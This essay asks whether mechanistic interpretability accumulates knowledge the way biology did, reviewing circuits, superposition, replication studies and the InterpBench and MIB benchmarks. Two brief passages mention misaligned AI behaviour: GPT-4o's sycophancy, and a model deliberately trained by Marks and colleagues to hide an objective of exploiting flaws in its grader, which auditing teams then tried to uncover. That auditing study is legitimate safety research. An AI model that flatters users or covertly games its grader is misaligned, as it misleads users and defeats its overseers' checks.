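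The map was useful straight away. Martin Chalfie and his colleagues had already used parts of it, and a laser that killed chosen cells, to work out which neurons make the worm back away from a touch. But forty years later nobody can derive the worm's behaviour from the map. It shows where neurons connect, but often not whether one excites or inhibits the other, or how strongly. It also omits chemical signals that spread between cells not joined by a synapse and can change how a whole circuit behaves. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and co-workers stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The responses often differed from predictions based on the anatomy, in part because of these chemical signals.

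The map let hundreds of laboratories test ideas about the same 302 cells, which they could identify by name from one animal to the next. But it is not an explanation by itself, and neither is the full list of a neural network's arithmetic operations.

Without shared organisms or an equivalent, each team studies its own system, and nobody knows whether a finding about one system holds for the others. Disagreements then go unresolved, because each side can say that the other studied something different.

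### What an observer in 1960 could have seen

These cases are famous because they succeeded, and like the example of Newton and Darwin, they leave out the researchers whose bold ideas failed. Ichiji Tasaki, one of the most eminent electrophysiologists of the 1960s, explained the nerve impulse without channels, proposing that large molecules in the membrane flip between two stable states. He had experimental evidence, and one of his experiments later helped Armstrong argue for channels. An outsider in 1965 would have had trouble telling which research programme would succeed.

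The signs also take very different amounts of time to appear. Hodgkin and Huxley reported their successful predictions in the same paper as their equations, and Meselson and Stahl settled how DNA copies itself five years after Watson and Crick's proposal. But the structure of the potassium channel took 46 years, and artificial circuits made of repressors took 39. Someone asking in 1960 whether the study of nerve membranes was accumulating knowledge would have found impressive predictions but no agreed mechanism. *The 70‐year search for the voltage‐sensing mechanism of ion channels* dates the start of this search to the 1952 papers, which left open how and where the currents cross the membrane.

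It would therefore be unfair to fault a young field for lacking a settled mechanism. A lack of successful predictions is more worrying, because in these cases researchers made them before their fields had matured.

### Results that did not hold up

The ordinary work of explanatory sciences is much less reliable than their famous experiments. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers published between 2010 and 2012. Timothy Errington and colleagues reported in 2021 that they had been able to repeat only 50, from 23 papers. None of the published papers described an experiment in enough detail for another laboratory to repeat it without asking the original team, and for about a third of the experiments the team was unhelpful or did not answer.

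The 50 experiments covered 158 separate effects. For effects originally reported as positive, the median effect was 85% smaller in the repeat. Errington and colleagues also judged 112 effects by five yes-or-no criteria of success, leaving out those to which not all five could be applied. Of the 97 positive effects in this group, 39 (40%) met at least three criteria, as did 12 of the 15 effects originally reported as null.

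A failed repeat does not prove the original wrong, since the second laboratory may have used slightly different cells or made its own mistakes. The sampled papers were also not typical of biology. But most of the effects were smaller when repeated, whereas random differences between laboratories would have made about as many effects grow as shrink.

Neuroscientists have found that the choice of analysis alone can change a result. Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and many co-workers gave 70 teams the same brain scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles. Each team tested the same nine hypotheses about which brain areas would respond, and answered yes or no to each. No two teams analysed the data in the same way.

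For one hypothesis, 84% of the teams said yes, and for three others only about 6% did. For the remaining five, between 21% and 37% said yes, so a reader's impression would have depended on which team published. The study, which appeared in 2020, also found that the teams' underlying maps of brain activity were more alike than their yes-or-no answers. When the organisers pooled the maps, they found areas of clear agreement. Much of the disagreement came from the choices teams made when turning a map into an answer.

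These findings weaken the argument that interpretability can do without benchmarks because biology and neuroscience did. Both fields published many results that others could not rely on, and for years nobody measured how many. Zach Furman's suggestion that interpretability should borrow its methods from physics or neuroscience calls for the same caution, because the neuroscientists in the study of 70 teams were using their field's standard methods.

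The lactose repressor is more trustworthy than a typical result in a cancer journal partly because so many people have used it. Many laboratories use it every day to switch genes on and off, and they would soon notice if it stopped working. A finding that nobody builds on never gets this kind of test, however careful the original work was. This is a reason to look for reuse in particular, since it also checks a field's existing results.

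### Metrics for tools

Biologists use metrics. They rank methods for predicting protein structures, compare microscopes by the smallest detail each can resolve, and closely follow the price of reading DNA. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in September 2001 and about $500 in 2022, a fall by a factor of more than 180,000. If the price had halved every two years, as the cost of computing roughly did for decades, it would have fallen by a factor of about 1,300.

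The price of sequencing DNA works well as a measure of progress because everyone agrees on what sequencing should produce. Laboratories can check a sequence by reading the same DNA again with another machine, and a cheaper sequence of the same accuracy is better. Lower prices also made new explanations possible, for instance by letting doctors find the mutation behind a rare disease in a single family.

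But nobody would say that biologists understand the genome 180,000 times better than they did in 2001. In 2016, when sequencing a human genome cost little more than $1,000, Clyde Hutchison, Craig Venter and their colleagues built a bacterium with the smallest genome they could get to work, which had 473 genes. They had written the complete sequence themselves, but they did not know what 149 of the genes did.

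## Whether research on neural networks shows the same signs of accumulation

In 2020, Chris Olah and his co-workers first set out the programme of explaining neural networks as circuits, as Barez and colleagues recount. The field is too young for us to fault it for having few settled mechanisms, but its researchers should already be reusing each other's concepts, confirming some of each other's findings and making predictions that come true.

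### Two concepts in wide use

An *induction head* is the second of two attention heads that together let a language model continue a pattern from earlier in a text. Suppose "Harry Potter" has appeared once and the model has just read "Harry" again. A head in an earlier layer has added information about the preceding word to each word's activations. The induction head uses this information to find the earlier word that was preceded by "Harry", which is "Potter", and makes the model more likely to write it next.

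In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic suggested that induction heads might account for most *in-context learning*, a model's ability to predict a text better after reading more of it. In their training runs, the heads formed just as this ability suddenly improved. Removing the heads from small models weakened the ability, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

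Engineers have since used the idea. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, credits induction heads with improving *state space models*, which keep a running summary of a text instead of looking back at every earlier word as a transformer does. Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and co-workers found that existing state space models did badly on a small task based on induction heads, in which a model must recall what followed a given symbol earlier in a sequence. They designed H3, a new model that could do the task and came close to transformers on ordinary text. They relied on the finding that language models need this kind of recall, but not on the details of the two heads.

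Potts gives other examples. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a new way of visualizing a network's internals to find a better ImageNet classifier. More recently, researchers noticed that image models were using unimportant patches of a picture as scratch space, and improved the models by adding slots for that use. But Potts also counts informal analysis as interpretability, such as the studies that led to better ways of encoding each word's position. By that definition, nearly any improvement that began with examining a model closely would qualify, so cases where a specific finding led to a specific design are better evidence.

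Potts admits that he has no success story for AI safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found the cause by examining its circuits or activations.

Later research has also narrowed the original claim about induction heads. Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared twelve language models in 2025 and found that learning from a few worked examples in a prompt depends mainly on other heads, which carry a representation of the task. Many of these heads had been induction heads earlier in training. Biologists narrowed the concept of the operon in much the same way.

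*Superposition* is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. In the smallest case, a single number $h$ must represent two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either 0 or 1. The network can store $h = x_1 - x_2$ and read the features back as $\max(0, h)$ and $\max(0, -h)$. This works when at most one feature is present. If both are present, they cancel out and the network reads both as 0.

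The benefit of the overlapping arrangement depends on how rare the features are. If each is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the other, both are present in only one input in 10,000, whereas a network that stored only $x_1$ would miss $x_2$ in one input in 100. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and co-workers showed that small networks learn overlapping arrangements when features are rare enough.

Sparse autoencoders depend on this hypothesis, since a dictionary with more features than the network has dimensions would otherwise make little sense. In 2025, Yizhou Liu and co-workers used the same hypothesis to study why larger models make fewer errors. Two random directions in $m$ dimensions have an average squared overlap of $1/m$, so if errors come mainly from features interfering with each other, doubling the number of dimensions should halve them. The language models they examined roughly followed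 this rule.

The hypothesis does not cover every feature, though. Joshua Engels and co-workers found in 2024 that some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle and use the circle to do arithmetic with days. A method that looks for one direction per feature will split such a circle into separate features.

### Adding on a clock

Modular addition is ordinary addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock. Neel Nanda and co-workers explained in 2023 how a small transformer had learned to do it with the numbers from 0 to 112. The network turns each number into angles around several circles, adds the angles for $a$ and $b$, and compares the result with every possible answer $c$. Leaving out differences in weight between the circles, the score of an answer is

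$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right),$$

where each $k$ is the number of times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around one circle. The right answer gets the full score of 1 from every circle. With a single circle and $k=1$, the neighbouring answer would get 0.998, which is too close for comfort. The network that Nanda's team studied most closely used five circles, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the right answer then scores 5 and its neighbour about −2.

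Nobody had predicted this method. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that people would carry digits instead, and that researchers understood the network's strategy only in retrospect.

Later that year Ziqian Zhong and co-workers found that similar networks sometimes do something else, which they called the "pizza" algorithm. Such a network does not add the angles. It takes the midpoint between the points for $a$ and $b$ on a circle. Writing $w$ for $2\pi k/113$, the midpoint is

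$$\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

The line from the centre through this midpoint depends only on the sum, which the network has to compute, but the midpoint's distance from the centre depends on the difference. If $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint falls at the centre and that circle gives no information about the sum. Unlike the output of a network that adds angles, a pizza network's output should therefore be less certain for some pairs than for others with the same sum. Zhong's team found both kinds of network, and could shift networks from one kind to the other with modest design changes.

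A similar disagreement arose over networks that learn to combine rearrangements of five objects, a harder task related to modular addition. One team explained these networks using matrices that represent the rearrangements, and another using special subsets of the rearrangements. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) argues from this case that peer review is not enough, since both papers had passed it and looked credible but contradicted each other. It took a third paper to show that each was partly right and that their methods had made the two impossible to compare.

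The third team, Wilson Wu and co-workers, also tested its explanation with compact proofs, the method that turns an explanation into a guarantee about accuracy. For 45% of the networks the team had trained, the new explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. The team could get no useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone.

In 2025 Gavin McCracken and co-workers proposed that the angle-adding and pizza networks both follow the same, more abstract algorithm. Their theory predicts that the number of circles a deep network needs grows with the logarithm of the modulus, so squaring the modulus would only double the number. Their experimental results matched this prediction.

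This sequence, which took only about two years, looks very much like the history of the ion channel, with a first account, a rival, and a broader account that keeps part of each. But these networks are tiny, and the researchers knew the exact rule they had trained them to follow, so everyone could agree on what a complete explanation would have to cover. Researchers have no comparable basis for agreement when a language model answers a question.

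### Features that change with the seed

A network starts training with random numbers, and a setting called the *seed* determines which numbers. If the features a sparse autoencoder finds are real parts of the model under study, retraining the autoencoder from another seed should find mostly the same features.

In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested whether autoencoders trained with different random seeds learn the same features from Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta. With a dictionary of about 131,000 features for one layer, only about 30% appeared again under a different seed. Xiangchen Song and co-workers got better agreement the same year by choosing the type of autoencoder carefully, and the matched features from their runs had an average correlation of 0.80. The two results are compatible because the first measures how many features have a counterpart, while the second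 measures how similar the best matches are.

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect the problem. An autoencoder turns an activation into a list of feature values and then reconstructs the activation from them. Mixing those values in any reversible way, then undoing the mixing before the reconstruction step, leaves the result unchanged. Requiring that few features be active at once rules out many of these mixtures but not all. A low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that the features are the ones the model uses. Joshi and colleagues propose using data in which the concepts vary separately. If every cheerful text in a collection is also about sport, for example, no method can separate a feature for cheerfulness from one for sport.

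An unstable feature can still be useful, for instance as a hint about why a model misbehaved. But training one autoencoder provides only weak evidence that a model "has" a certain feature, because the feature might not appear in another training run.

### A finding that others could check within a week

In neuroscience, global workspace theory holds that the brain's specialized processes share a small part of their information through a common hub, and that this is the part people can put into words and reason with. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which Anthropic published in July, reports that language models have a small set of internal representations with a similar role.

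They found them with a tool called the *Jacobian lens*. If $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and $h_{\text{final}}$ the activation at the last layer, at the same word or a later one, the tool computes the average

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

over a thousand prompts. This tells researchers which words the model would become more likely to write, now or later, if a given activation were slightly stronger. When the team suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning. The team does not claim that models share the brain's architecture, and it takes no position on whether they have experiences.

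Anthropic invited Nanda, who works for a competitor, to review the paper and gave him an early draft. Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, reports an attempt by his group to repeat the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model from another company. The results were mixed:

- Experiments on words in several languages and on misspelled words replicated.
- The model could report what the researchers had inserted into its activations, but the effect was weak. Telling it to think about something had a moderate effect.
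- The layers fell into separate bands, as in the original, but less cleanly.
- For questions that require an intermediate step, such as the capital of the country that makes champagne, changing the intermediate representation (France) did alter the answer. But changing the answer's own representation (Paris) worked better every time, so the experiment did not show that the model goes through the intermediate step.
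- The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed.

Nanda still accepts that the workspace exists in some form and considers the core claims replicated. He suspects the failures come from his team's mistakes or from the weaker model, and either could be true. But he could not reproduce the kind of arithmetic result that he had found particularly convincing in Anthropic's paper. For now, the broad finding has some independent support, but the evidence for much of the detail comes from Anthropic's own models.

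The tool spread quickly. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens*, a public page for trying the method, covered ten more open models within days of its launch, and one programmer's *JLence* project reimplemented the method on a Mac from the written description. Nanda's group needed only 25 prompts to fit its version. Running the tool on more models lets others test the claims about what it finds with little effort, but does not itself confirm those claims.

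### GPT-2 small as a laboratory animal

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters and 144 attention heads, and is tiny by current standards. Interpretability researchers keep returning to it for the reasons Delbrück gave his colleagues for all studying the same seven viruses. They have an advantage over biologists because every laboratory can download an identical copy of the model.

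Kevin Wang and co-workers published the best-known analysis of GPT-2 small's inner workings in 2022. They studied a task called *indirect object identification*. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model usually continues with "Mary". According to Wang's team, some attention heads detect that "John" appears twice, a second group uses this to rule out "John", and a third copies the remaining name. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups and, on its own, reproduces 87% of the model's preference for the right name. Gao compared his much smaller circuits with this one.

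Other teams have gone back to it many times:

- Wang's team had found heads that push *against* the right name, and could not say why a model would have them. In 2023 Callum McDougall and co-workers explained the main one. When the model is about to repeat a word from earlier in the text, the head makes that word less likely. This accounts for about 77% of the head's effect on ordinary text, far beyond sentences about Mary and John.
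- Jatin Nainani and co-workers tried prompts in which both names appear twice. If the circuit worked only as Wang's team had described, it should fail here, because neither name stands out as the repeated one. It kept working, so the published description was incomplete even though the team had found the right heads.
- Joseph Miller and co-workers showed in 2024 that the circuit's faithfulness score depends heavily on details, such as whether researchers remove whole heads or single connections between them.

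The circuit's broad outline held up in these studies, and researchers now know more about it than Wang's team did. Few other circuits have been studied as much.

Jack Merullo and co-workers found much the same circuit in the next larger GPT-2. When asked the colour of an object in a list, a task that looks quite different, the model used about 78% of the same heads but performed poorly. The researchers reasoned that a few middle heads were not doing the job they did in the task with names. When they adjusted four of these heads to behave as they did in that task, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. Curt Tigges and co-workers followed several such circuits in models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Individual heads changed roles from one model to the next, and even during training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same.

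Evidence from larger models is more limited. In 2023 Tom Lieberum and co-workers studied how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. The usual techniques still identified a small set of important attention heads, but the researchers' account of what those heads represent held only partly when they replaced the letters labelling the answers with other labels.

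GPT-2 small falls somewhere between the squid and the worm by Ankeny and Leonelli's standard for model organisms. Researchers use standard copies of it, share tools and exchange results, but no one is close to understanding the whole model. The models people most want to understand are also thousands of times larger and are trained in ways that GPT-2 was not.

### Predictions about large networks

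The best numerical predictions about neural networks are about training. Anyone who trains a network must first choose its *hyperparameters*, such as the learning rate, which sets how far each step of training moves the parameters. The best learning rate for a small network is usually wrong for a large one, and trying many values on a large network is expensive.

Theorists worked out how the right learning rate should change as a network gets wider. In a network whose layers are $n$ units wide, each unit adds up $n$ incoming signals. With the usual training method, each step moves every weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$. These changes tend to push the sum in the same direction, so the sum changes by something like $n\eta$. To keep that change the same in a wider network, $\eta$ has to shrink in proportion to $1/n$. If the width grows 16-fold, the learning rate for these layers should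 fall to a sixteenth of its previous value.

In 2022 Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues combined this with similar rules for the other layers. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters, transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion, and beat the published results for a GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model once. Simon and colleagues list such transfer as one way theory already guides practice.

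This is the kind of success Hodgkin and Huxley had in predicting the speed of the nerve impulse. But it belongs to learning mechanics and doesn't help predict what a particular model will write.

Predictions from a network's internal mechanisms are rarer and less exact. Researchers used the bracket circuit to predict which lists would confuse the model. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and co-workers at OpenAI found neurons in an image model that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. If the model used these neurons to label pictures, a written word should be able to override the picture. Goh's team stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and the model called it an iPod.

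Anthropic's workspace paper also contains a prediction. If a model reasons silently with representations of things it might say, then training it to state ethical principles when interrupted should also improve its behaviour when it is not interrupted. Gurnee and colleagues report that it did, and that most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the new representations. Nanda liked the experiment but thought several other theories of how language models work could have suggested it. A prediction that rival theories share does little to support any one of them, as Meselson and Stahl's first generation of bacteria showed.

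### Moving a head's activation to another prompt

Claims about attention heads also imply predictions that researchers seldom test. If a head carries the instruction to add, copying its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tested this prediction on three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using simple questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times.

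Quirke first chose attention heads that seemed, by the usual criteria, to have a particular role. In Qwen, for example, removing five heads made correct answers to questions about times roughly 6.5 times less likely, but other kinds of answer at most 1.6 times less likely. A simple classifier could identify the kind of question from the heads. Restoring the leading head's activation while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage.

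He then moved that head's activation from a prompt about adding times to one about subtracting them, which made the answer to the addition about 3.4 times more likely. But moving the activation between two prompts that asked for the same computation made the corresponding answer about 3.8 times more likely. The head was carrying general information about the first prompt, and nothing suggested that it carried addition in particular.

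None of the heads that Quirke reports on passed the transfer test, but he ran the complete version on only about eight of the fifteen combinations of model and question type. The test may also miss instructions that are present. When he checked the method by inserting a known task representation into a prompt that left the task open, the success rate rose from 27% to 80%, but the same representation could not override an explicit instruction to do the opposite. Quirke concludes only that the four kinds of evidence are separate, and that a head can show three of them but not the last.

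### Claims that go further than their evidence

Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how often interpretability papers word their claims more strongly than their methods allow. They used the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which has three rungs. For a model that refuses harmful requests, a claim on the lowest rung is that certain activations occur together with refusal. A claim on the middle rung is that changing the activations changes how often the model refuses. A claim on the top rung is about what the model would have done with one particular prompt if the activations had been different. Joshi and colleagues also put claims to have found *the* circuit on the top rung, because they imply that no other circuit would explain the behavior.

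The team took 186 claims from 50 papers and assigned one rung to each claim's method and another to its wording. Of the 185 claims it could score, 53.5% had wording on a higher rung than their method, usually one rung higher. The share was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain it. The problem was worst in papers on finding circuits.

Claude Opus 4.5 made the main ratings with some human oversight. Seven language models, including Claude, then rated all the claims again from fixed instructions. Their agreement was 0.66 on the methods and 0.56 on the wording, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The wording score was below the researchers' target of 0.6, and all seven models agreed on the wording of only about a third of the claims. Claude's estimate of overstatement fell from 53.5% in the main ratings to 41.9% under the fixed instructions.

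The result depends heavily on how one reads ordinary verbs. Raters had to put "encodes" on the top rung, even in a claim that a model "may encode" something. Yet the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to authors treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association, the lowest rung. Since the people who wrote the rules read the word both ways, many authors probably meant the weaker sense. Treating conventional phrases more leniently lowers the overall figure to 47%. Joshi and colleagues also warn against citing their result as evidence that the findings are wrong, and one of the papers they used to calibrate the ratings had strong wording and results that several groups had replicated.

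The study is better evidence about how papers communicate their findings than about whether those findings are true. Communication still matters for accumulation, because people who build on a paper need to know what it established. For example, a reader who takes "the circuit" to mean the only circuit will not look for a second one.

Lan and colleagues want the field to fix this by keeping better records. They propose a public platform for replications, failed attempts and small corrections, which now tend to get lost in chat servers and on social media. They also propose a system for tracing which claims depend on which experiments. Biologists similarly agreed in 2001 on the minimum that a paper must report about experiments that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. Lan and colleagues do not want their guidelines to become a test of a paper's quality, since a study can satisfy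 a checklist and still be wrong.

### Which signs are present

Researchers clearly reuse concepts. People outside interpretability have designed models around induction heads, and others have found where induction heads and superposition stop applying.

Research on neural networks partly shows two signs of accumulation. Researchers have confirmed and refined mechanisms in small networks with known tasks and in a few GPT-2 circuits, but the features that sparse autoencoders find in larger models often fail the most basic test of repeatability. Researchers also share model organisms and tools, but nobody has shown how much of what they learn this way applies to the largest models.

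Successful predictions are the weakest of the four signs, though there are some. Biologists made successful predictions early, so the youth of neural network research is less of an excuse here. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues, who include many of the field's leading researchers, listed predicting how a model will act in unseen situations among the field's goals, and wrote that the field still had a long way to go towards most of them. The successful predictions since then each concern a single behaviour, and in most cases the researchers chose that behaviour because they already had a mechanism for it.

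## Whether explanations of neural networks can themselves be benchmarked

The dispute over a shared scoreboard would matter much less if researchers could score explanations as they score classifiers, by comparing them with known correct answers. To do that, they need systems whose workings they already understand. A well-known experiment of this kind tested the methods of neuroscience on a computer chip.

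### The Donkey Kong transistor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applies standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari games console. Engineers understand this chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out with units such as adders, and stores the result. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and built the simulation, which tracks all 3,510 of its transistors. Jonas and Kording treated starting up each of three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as a "behaviour".

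They disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 were each needed for some games but not others, and a few of these for only one game. From results like these, a neuroscientist might wrongly conclude that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong was specialized for that game.

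The transistor belongs to some simple device, such as an adder, that one game happens to use while starting up and the other two don't. It has no function specific to that game. Removing it does make the game fail, but as with attention heads, the ablation doesn't show what the part does.

Other methods produced results that looked like discoveries. The switching rates of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although those transistors had no direct role in setting it. A statistical method for tracing influence between regions correctly found that the chip's registers affect its accumulator, but missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Another method picked out the chip's clock signal from the activity of all the transistors together. These results would not have led anyone to the cycle of fetching, decoding and executing instructions.

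Jonas and Kording concede that they would have learned more from ablation if the chip had repeated a single operation instead of starting a game, so part of the failure came from the choice of behaviour. They advise scientists to try a method on a system they understand before trusting it on one they don't, which still seems sound. But Jonas and Kording didn't score their results. They compared them with what engineering students learn and judged that the results fell well short. To rank methods, researchers would need many systems they already understand and a rule for counting correct answers.

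### Networks built around a known algorithm

Interpretability researchers can build networks whose mechanisms they already know. In 2023 David Lindner and co-workers released Tracr, a tool that translates short programs into the weights of a transformer without any training, so the programmer knows which component carries out each step. But the resulting networks look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and their features never overlap in superposition. A method that works on them might therefore fail on trained networks.

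In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) make more realistic networks by training new transformers to follow the compiled programs. They assign each step of a program to a component of the transformer and use swaps to train the component to carry out that step. Suppose one step counts the opening brackets in a text. The researchers run the program on a text with two opening brackets, replace that count with the count of five from another text, and record the program's output. They make the matching swap in the transformer by copying the assigned component's activation from the second text into the run on the first. Training penalizes the transformer whenever its output differs from the program's.

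A further penalty applies if swapping a component with no assigned step changes the output. When Gupta and colleagues left this penalty out, such components helped compute the output, so the supposedly known circuit was wrong.

The collection contains 86 small transformers, 85 of which follow compiled programs. The other follows a simplified version of the circuit that Kevin Wang's team described for sentences about Mary and John. To test a method, researchers have it score the importance of every connection in a network, then compute how often a random connection from the true circuit outscores a random connection from outside it. A perfect method gets 1, and guessing gets about 0.5.

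On 16 of these networks, a method called ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which uses gradients to learn which parts of a network to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison had found little difference between the two, but it relied mainly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, which may be wrong. Having more reliable answers to check against settled which method was better, at least for these networks.

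But Gupta and colleagues noticed that their transformers had unusually small gradients, perhaps because they had trained them until they followed the programs perfectly. Gradients measure how much a small change inside the network affects its output, so small ones would handicap subnetwork probing, which relies on gradients. Part of ACDC's advantage may therefore come from how the researchers built the networks. Small gradients can't explain all of the advantage, since another method that uses gradients did about as well as ACDC.

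The known answers were also open to doubt. Freezing the components outside a circuit at their average values did not change the output, but setting them to zero sometimes did. Gupta and colleagues think this may mean that the circuits "are not entirely true", though many researchers consider setting activations to zero an unreliable test.

Researchers can also train a full-sized language model to have a known property without specifying the algorithm that produces it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting known flaws in the system that graded its answers. Four teams who did not know the objective tried to find it. The three that succeeded had access to the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. This test is far more realistic than one built on a transformer that counts brackets,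 but the correct answer is the model's objective rather than the computation behind it. Because a team that searched the training data could score as well as one that traced the mechanism, the exercise measures whether methods are useful to an investigator.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which looks much more like benchmarks in the rest of machine learning. It uses four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Its tasks include the sentences about Mary and John, two-digit arithmetic and school science questions. Researchers upload their results, the organisers score them on private test data, and two public leaderboards rank the methods.

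One leaderboard is for finding circuits. The benchmark pairs each test input with an altered input that usually calls for a different answer. To score a circuit, the organisers run the model on the original but give every component outside the circuit the activation it has on the altered input. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the model should still prefer the original answer. Write $m(C)$ for the strength of this preference when only circuit $C$ works normally, $m(N)$ for the preference of the whole network, and $m(\varnothing)$ for the preference when nothing works normally. The circuit's faithfulness is

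$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

If the three preferences are 2, 4 and −4, the faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75. A circuit that behaves exactly like the whole network gets 1.

Larger circuits are usually more faithful, so each method has to supply circuits of several sizes $k$, where $k$ is the fraction of the network's connections. MIB then computes two scores:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

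The circuit performance ratio (CPR), for which higher is better, rewards methods for finding parts that help the model get the answer right. The circuit-model distance (CMD), for which zero is best, rewards circuits that behave like the model, including its mistakes.

The two scores can favour very different circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. One entry combined the importance scores from several existing methods. On the Mary and John sentences in GPT-2 small, it got the best CPR, 2.43, and an excellent CMD of 0.03. No single set of circuits could get both scores. The average distance from 1 is at least as large as the distance of the average from 1, so circuits with a CPR of 2.43 must have a CMD of at least 1.43. The circuits with the best CPR preferred the right name more than twice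 as strongly as the model does. A circuit can do this by leaving out parts that reduce the preference for the right name, such as the heads that Wang's team found. Such a circuit may be useful to somebody who wants to improve the model, but it describes the model's behaviour poorly. Only CMD penalizes this.

Only three teams submitted methods for finding circuits, eight in all, and one team submitted two for finding variables. The circuit entries' scores were uneven, although Arad and colleagues say that all of them performed especially well. One entry had a CMD of 0.02 on the Mary and John sentences in GPT-2 small but 0.57 on the same task in Qwen 2.5, where random circuits get 0.72 and several methods get 0.02 or better. Another got 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, where a simple older method gets 0.09.

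None of the entries has a score for the one network in the benchmark whose circuit is known, which the organisers trained in the same way as the InterpBench networks. That omission matters because a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour without being the mechanism, as Drori's unfaithful circuits did. Mueller and colleagues tested one method that measures the effect of every connection directly, by swapping its activation and looking at the output. It had the best CMD of any method on GPT-2 small, 0.02. On the known circuit, where a perfect score is 1, it got 0.28, while random importance scores got 0.44. Mueller and colleagues ran this slow method on fewer examples than the others, which may explain the result, and a single network is limited evidence.

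### Scoring a step in the model's reasoning

MIB's other leaderboard is for finding variables, the quantities that a model supposedly computes on the way to its answer. For example, a researcher might claim that a language model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. The carry is 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47. If the claim is right, replacing the carry in the first problem with the carry from the second should change the answer from 42 to 32. The researcher submits the place in the activations where the carry is supposed to be, the organisers make the replacements, and the score is the percentage that produce the predicted answer.

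This is a good test of an explanation, because it turns a claim about the inside of the network into a specific and odd prediction. But when Mueller and colleagues looked for the carry, every method they tried performed at chance in the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, and had only slight success in Llama 3.1. The researchers suggest that these models may have no carry at all, or may store it in a form that the methods cannot detect. A low score could therefore mean either a wrong hypothesis or a poor method. It is a serious possibility that the models have no carry, because the small networks that learned addition on a clock didn't carry digits either.

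Results for multiple-choice questions were much better. The hypothesis is that the model first works out the position of the right choice and then looks up the letter at that position. For Gemma 2 2B on easy science questions, the best method located the letter with an average score of 88% across layers.

### Known or natural, but not both

Zach Furman argued that interpretability lacks the filter that benchmarks provide elsewhere in machine learning. One of InterpBench's creators replied by asking why the field should not simply require every method to recover the known algorithms of suitable model organisms. Researchers would then have only one problem to solve, making the model organisms realistic enough, instead of guarding against every possible source of error. InterpBench might not have solved that problem, but the creator thought a better version could.

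Furman agreed that this was a good direction but saw a dilemma. If researchers train a network in the ordinary way, they don't know whether it learned the algorithm they expected. If they force it to learn a particular algorithm, the training method or the algorithm may be unrealistic. He thinks that in either case nobody can trust a rising score on InterpBench as they would one on a language model test, and that researchers still need careful experiments.

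Both sides of the dilemma have already caused problems for benchmarks. MIB uses naturally trained models, and nobody knows whether those models add numbers by carrying the one. InterpBench uses networks trained to implement specified algorithms, and their gradients are unusually small.

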